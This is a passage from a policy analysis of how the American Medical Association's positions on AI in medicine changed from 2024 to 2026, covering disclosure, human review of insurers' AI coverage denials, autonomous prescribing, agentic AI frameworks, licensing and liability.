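The AMA also added rules on reducing bias and called for health care AI to be "evidence-based". It barely changed the long list of information that developers should disclose. But in the discussion before the rules, the AMA said in November that developers should provide this information, whereas in June it had said they should "consider voluntarily providing" it.

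The Practice Section got the risk-based approach to disclosure it wanted, but not the categories of AI or the general notice for office software. The AMA also kept a broad rule that AI directly affecting patient care, access, decisions or the medical record must appear in that record, even where nobody has to tell the patient about it. This does little to address the reviewers' objection that doctors don't document every tool. The AMA did not fix the ambiguous wording "to both physicians and/or patients" either.

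Under the narrower labeling rule, an AI-drafted note from one doctor to another no longer needs a label, but an AI-drafted message to a patient still needs one, even if her doctor has reviewed it. On this point the AMA's policy is stricter than California's law.

In June the AMA expected a physician to exercise judgment but hadn't said who should be present at the "intervention points". The new definition of a qualified human excludes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, including those who treat patients without a doctor's supervision. The AMA has long opposed giving other professions more authority to practice medicine, and it applied the same view to AI.

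The definition also excludes many physicians. Suppose a family doctor uses software to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. If she couldn't read the photographs herself, she isn't qualified to review the software's answer, and the clinic needs an eye specialist. The requirement is sensible, because someone who can't do a task will often miss mistakes in it, but clinics buy such software largely because they have no specialist. The AMA also says that a human should "generally" be able to override the software, "with few exceptions", but it doesn't list the exceptions.

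The American Medical Association's *Reports of the Board of Trustees* (2024) show that delegates "referred for decision" item 4f, which leaves the choice to the Board rather than rejecting the item. Item 4f was almost certainly the ban on putting confidential information into generative AI. The ban was the sixth rule on generative AI in the June text, and it is the only one of those rules missing from the adopted policy.

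Without it, the policy is more consistent. Doctors can use a secure product to draft notes from patient records if they follow privacy law and have the right contract with the supplier.

The new part, on misinformation, responds to Kroft's complaint. Under it, journals should require researchers to disclose their use of AI, refuse to list AI systems as authors, and make human authors responsible for checking what the software wrote. These rules will help with careless authors but will do less about people who sell or submit fake papers and have no reason to disclose anything. Developers should reveal the sources of their training data and give users a way to report false content.

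In its rules on misinformation, the AMA requires "developers of AI systems" to accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. Elsewhere in the policy, this requirement applies only to developers of *autonomous* AI. Read literally, the broader wording would make a developer liable when a tool that only assists a radiologist misses a tumor, a case the 2023 principles left open. The AMA probably didn't intend such a large change, since it placed the sentence in a part about false content and presents it as consistent with its 2019 policy, which covers only autonomous systems. A lawyer for an injured patient, or for the radiologist, could still quote the sentence.

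The rules for insurers didn't change, including the overly broad ban on algorithms built from "similar" patients. The June resolution on insurers had gone further in one respect, calling for a reviewer from the same specialty whenever an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, with or without AI. The November policy requires that review only when an automated system recommends denying or limiting care.

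## Insurers' AI, autonomous AI and liability, 2025 and 2026

The AMA left its rules for insurers unchanged in November 2024, but by then some state legislators were writing their own. In an issue brief for state legislators, the AMA (2024) counted about 20 AI bills related to health care that states had passed that year. Most just set up task forces to study the subject. Only California had passed a law on when a health plan may use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary.

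### State laws on insurers' AI

California's SB 1120 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. The tools must also be open to audit and must not discriminate.

Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815, which bars insurers and their agents from using algorithms or AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. A trained and qualified human must make that finding, and the Texas Department of Insurance can audit how insurers use the software, according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

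The word "partly" could make the Texas law stricter than the AMA's rules. Suppose an insurer's software marks a three-week rehabilitation stay as probably unnecessary, and a doctor then reads the patient's record, agrees and denies the request. The AMA allows this if the doctor has the right license and specialty and has given the patient's physician a chance to discuss the case. The Texas law, read literally, might not, because the software helped produce the denial. An insurer would answer that the doctor alone made the determination. But if that answer is enough, it also covers a doctor who signs whatever the software suggests, and the state could tell the two kinds of review apart only by auditing how the reviewers work.

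Unlike the AMA's principles, California's law accepts reviewers who aren't physicians. Bills introduced in Oklahoma and New York in 2024 were closer to the AMA's approach. They would have let AI approve care but required a physician to review any decision against the patient.

There is little evidence that the AMA shaped either law. Pierce credits the Texas Medical Association with backing SB 815, and the AMA's brief describes the California law without mentioning any AMA role in it. In 2026 the Texas association asked its delegates to take its AI policy to the AMA, whose House of Delegates adopted a version.

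National regulators have done less. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said that Medicare Advantage plans could use AI to assist with coverage decisions but not to override the rules on medical necessity. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners wrote a model bulletin reminding insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, and 19 jurisdictions had adopted it by December 2024.

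### The June 2026 policy on coverage decisions

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates opposed using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage, according to the AMA. It also told the AMA to seek state and federal laws on disclosure and audits, which Henry (2026) describes in detail in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

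An insurer that denies care would have to give the patient and her physician the clinical logic, the evidence and the version history of any AI tool it used. The version history is the main addition to the earlier rules. If an insurer uses software to deny a scan in March and updates the software in April, a doctor who appeals in May needs to know which version was used for the denial. Otherwise she may be arguing against criteria the insurer no longer uses.

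The audits would take place at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. Under the 2023 principles, insurers were to check regularly that their systems weren't increasing denials, whereas the new audits would check whether a tool reflects current guidelines. A tool could follow the guidelines exactly and still increase denials by rejecting requests that human reviewers used to approve. The policy doesn't specify who would do the audits.

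Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) linked the vote to an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was leading to more denials of prior authorization and 75% said denials had risen over the past five years. The AMA had published the same 61% figure in February 2025, from a December 2024 survey of 1,000 practicing physicians, so it was probably about 18 months old when the House voted. The figure measures physicians' concern, and a doctor who receives a denial usually can't tell whether software was involved, so the survey can't show that AI caused the increase.

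When the insurers' trade group, AHIP, announced voluntary pledges on prior authorization in June 2025, it said that medical professionals already reviewed every request refused on clinical grounds and would continue to do so. That statement addresses the fear of fully automatic denials, but it doesn't commit insurers to using a physician from the right specialty or to reviewing requests more carefully than Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

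*Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reports that the American Hospital Association also wants clinicians involved when algorithms affect prior authorization. Hospitals aren't neutral either, because they lose money when insurers deny care.

### Doctronic and the treating physician

The AMA's rules for insurers assume that a human can take over from the software. But in a pilot project, Utah allowed a company called Doctronic to have AI renew prescriptions independently.

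Tyroch (2026) cited the pilot in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution to the AMA's section for physicians in private practice. She also cited a bill in Congress on letting AI prescribe drugs and a model state law for an autonomous AI "provider", written by the Texas policy group Cicero. Tyroch wanted the AMA to draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. She also wanted a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI to get its own license, though that law alone would probably have achieved little, since the federation doesn't issue licenses.

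The policy the House adopted in June came from the Texas delegation. It covers autonomous and semiautonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing, care management and other functions. The AMA will seek laws requiring such tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to have auditable data on safety and effectiveness. After the meeting, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote about the Utah pilot in *The Salt Lake Tribune*, arguing that physicians must be able to trust that these systems have first been rigorously evaluated.

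The AMA hasn't explained what counts as "direction". If a doctor must approve every refill of a man's blood pressure medicine, the software saves her little work. If she can authorize a year of refills in advance, as long as his readings stay normal, the software acts alone each time, though arguably still at her direction. Patients without a regular doctor couldn't use the service under either interpretation, and they may be the ones it would help most.

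In a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for hospital medical staffs, Gold instead proposed that physicians meet regularly, perhaps every week, to review the outcomes of *all* patients whose care had involved an AI recommendation. This would soon become unmanageable. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reported that 81% of physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. Reviewing a sample of cases, chosen by risk, would be more realistic.

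### Does a physician have to stay in the loop?

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article in which Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and colleagues argued that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. As Owens (2026) summarized their case in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information from patients, choosing tests, making diagnoses, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his colleagues expect autonomous AI that is better than doctors to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

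If they are right, a doctor who overrides the software will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The benefit of supervision then depends on how often she catches the software's mistakes compared with how often she adds her own. That will vary by task, and the AMA's policy of putting a qualified physician in nearly every decision makes little allowance for the variation.

Whyte replied that "simply performing a diagnostic test" isn't the practice of medicine, which he called an art. This doesn't address the argument Emanuel and his colleagues made, which was about choosing tests and interpreting the results. The AMA's own policy treats those as medical decisions that need a physician. A clinician writing for the Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm, made the better objection that the article measures medicine as a set of separate cognitive tasks. A system could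 do well on each task and still miss something about a patient that a doctor at the bedside would notice.

The AMA's position that month was more flexible than Whyte's remarks suggest. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society, lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgment, human connection and the responsible use of technology. Its stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Other clinicians, patients or technology could take over some of those tasks, and physicians would help decide which.

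Both sides worry that physicians will lose skills. Emanuel and his colleagues cited this as a reason not to rely on physicians. In the AMA's survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about it, and concern was highest among those in their first ten years of practice. The problem is serious for the 2024 policy, which relies on reviewers who could do the work without AI. If radiologists read fewer scans unaided as the technology spreads, fewer of them will qualify as reviewers, and the safeguard will weaken.

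On October 1, the AMA and five groups representing family doctors, pediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons issued the *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). The AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence," had evidently spread, because the College's 2024 policy paper had "artificial intelligence" in its title.

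### Clinical authority and licenses

Later in October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multistep tasks with little or no supervision. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, summarized its position as being that evidence must justify any clinical authority given to AI. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, the AMA poses four questions about the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable for what it does. The agent must also keep performing well after it gets permission.

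The October framework slightly loosens the 2024 policy, which called for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions" but didn't explain how a system could become an exception. Under the framework, an agent that adjusts insulin doses, for example, might in principle be allowed to make small changes by itself if trials showed that it did so safely. But the framework doesn't repeal anything the House has adopted, and the June policy would still require the agent to work at the treating physician's direction. For now, the AMA has mostly changed its reasoning. It accepts that evidence could justify giving clinical work to software, whereas its earlier policy started from the need for a physician.

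In November, the AMA wrote in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. In its press release, the AMA distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Five months earlier, delegates had ordered a study of how states might regulate and license autonomous systems.

The two positions are compatible because software can have permission to do a task without being a doctor. The ban on licenses may therefore matter less than it appears to. Utah let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions without making it a physician, and other states could do the same through pilots or a new legal category.

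### Who is liable

In its 2025 response to the White House's AI plan, the AMA repeated that it wanted liability "appropriately apportioned" and limited for physicians. On October 29, 2026, it released a more specific liability framework. In *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, Muoio (2026) described the framework as building on the AMA's recent guidance on how organizations should govern clinical AI.

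Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA's framework gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between the software and the patient when they don't control much of its design and installation. Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses require one party to a contract to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a developer's mistake.

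Two weeks later the AMA called for state and federal legislation (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The table compares the new positions with the older ones.

| Subject | 2019 to 2024 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for physicians | If they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about the tool | If they use the tool as intended |
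| Liability insurance | Developers of autonomous AI should carry it | Laws should require it of AI companies |
| Required use of a tool | Whoever issues the mandate is liable if it prevents others from reducing the harm | Hospitals, insurers and vendors are responsible if the required use leads to harmful errors |
| Contracts | Opposes gag clauses | Also targets vendors' indemnification clauses |

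The change on required tools closes the gap in the 2023 principles concerning hospitals that let doctors overrule a tool but don't give them time to do so. Under the new position, as Bettelheim reports it, those hospitals would also be responsible for harmful errors.

The new protection for physicians is harder to defend. Suppose a doctor follows the instructions for a tool that predicts sepsis, even though a colleague has warned her that it misses cases in older patients. Under the 2024 policy, she could lose her protection because she had reason to know of a concern. If using the tool as intended is now enough, she keeps her protection and has less reason to act on the warning. The AMA could avoid this by requiring both that physicians use the tool as intended and that they have no reason to know of a concern.

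The AMA has a stronger case where the doctor can't check what the software did. It gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis. Bettelheim also mentions triage software that misjudges how sick a patient is without the attending doctor knowing. Suing the doctor in these cases would do little to prevent similar errors.

Moving liability to developers could make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how a product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the AI caused the harm. The companies involved may blame each other, or may already have shifted liability by contract. In an Alabama case over a heart-screening tool and a patient's death, the developer avoided liability because its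 license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a new law had also protected the doctor, the family might have had nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a developer could pay. Patients would still have to prove their cases, but the performance data that the AMA wants disclosed would help.

Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are already holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. "You can't just hold the end user responsible," he said. If that trend continues, physicians may have less need for special protection from liability than the AMA believes.

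### The FDA and generative AI

Regulating products before they reach patients could prevent some of these lawsuits. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI medical devices much as physicians are assessed. The AMA responded in October by calling for risk-based oversight, which applies its 2019 rule to a newer technology.

AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. So the manufacturers also favor matching oversight to risk, and the disagreement is over who monitors a product once it is in use. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because hospitals can't see how the models work. The AMA's 2024 policy asks developers to disclose their monitoring after sale. None of this would apply to health care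 software that isn't a medical device.

### Physicians' interests and patients' safety

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that the AMA used medical licensing to restrict the number of doctors and keep their incomes high. Its positions on AI are open to the same charge. The AMA wants software to work under physicians, wants other parties to carry more of the liability, and excludes nurse practitioners from its definition of a qualified human. Insurers' denials harm patients, but they also cost doctors money. The August framework on physicians' role is subtitled "An Enduring Scope of Practice", a phrase from the profession's long disputes with other clinicians.

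The AMA and its allies reply that supervision protects patients. Vaidya notes that an agent working through several steps on its own could do serious harm before a clinician has time to intervene. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, warned that replacing doctors' decisions with AI would break down the relationship between patient and physician. Still, 70% of physicians in the AMA's survey saw AI as a way to automate the work that contributes to burnout.

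Both motives are probably present, and most of the AMA's policies serve both. A rule against automatic denials, for example, helps patients get care and doctors get paid. The motives would conflict if good trials found that, for some task, patients did better with AI alone than with physicians alone or physicians using AI. The October framework would then favor letting the software do that task by itself, but the June policy would still require a physician to direct it. In June, the AMA's science council reported that AI's long-term effect on patients' outcomes was still undetermined.
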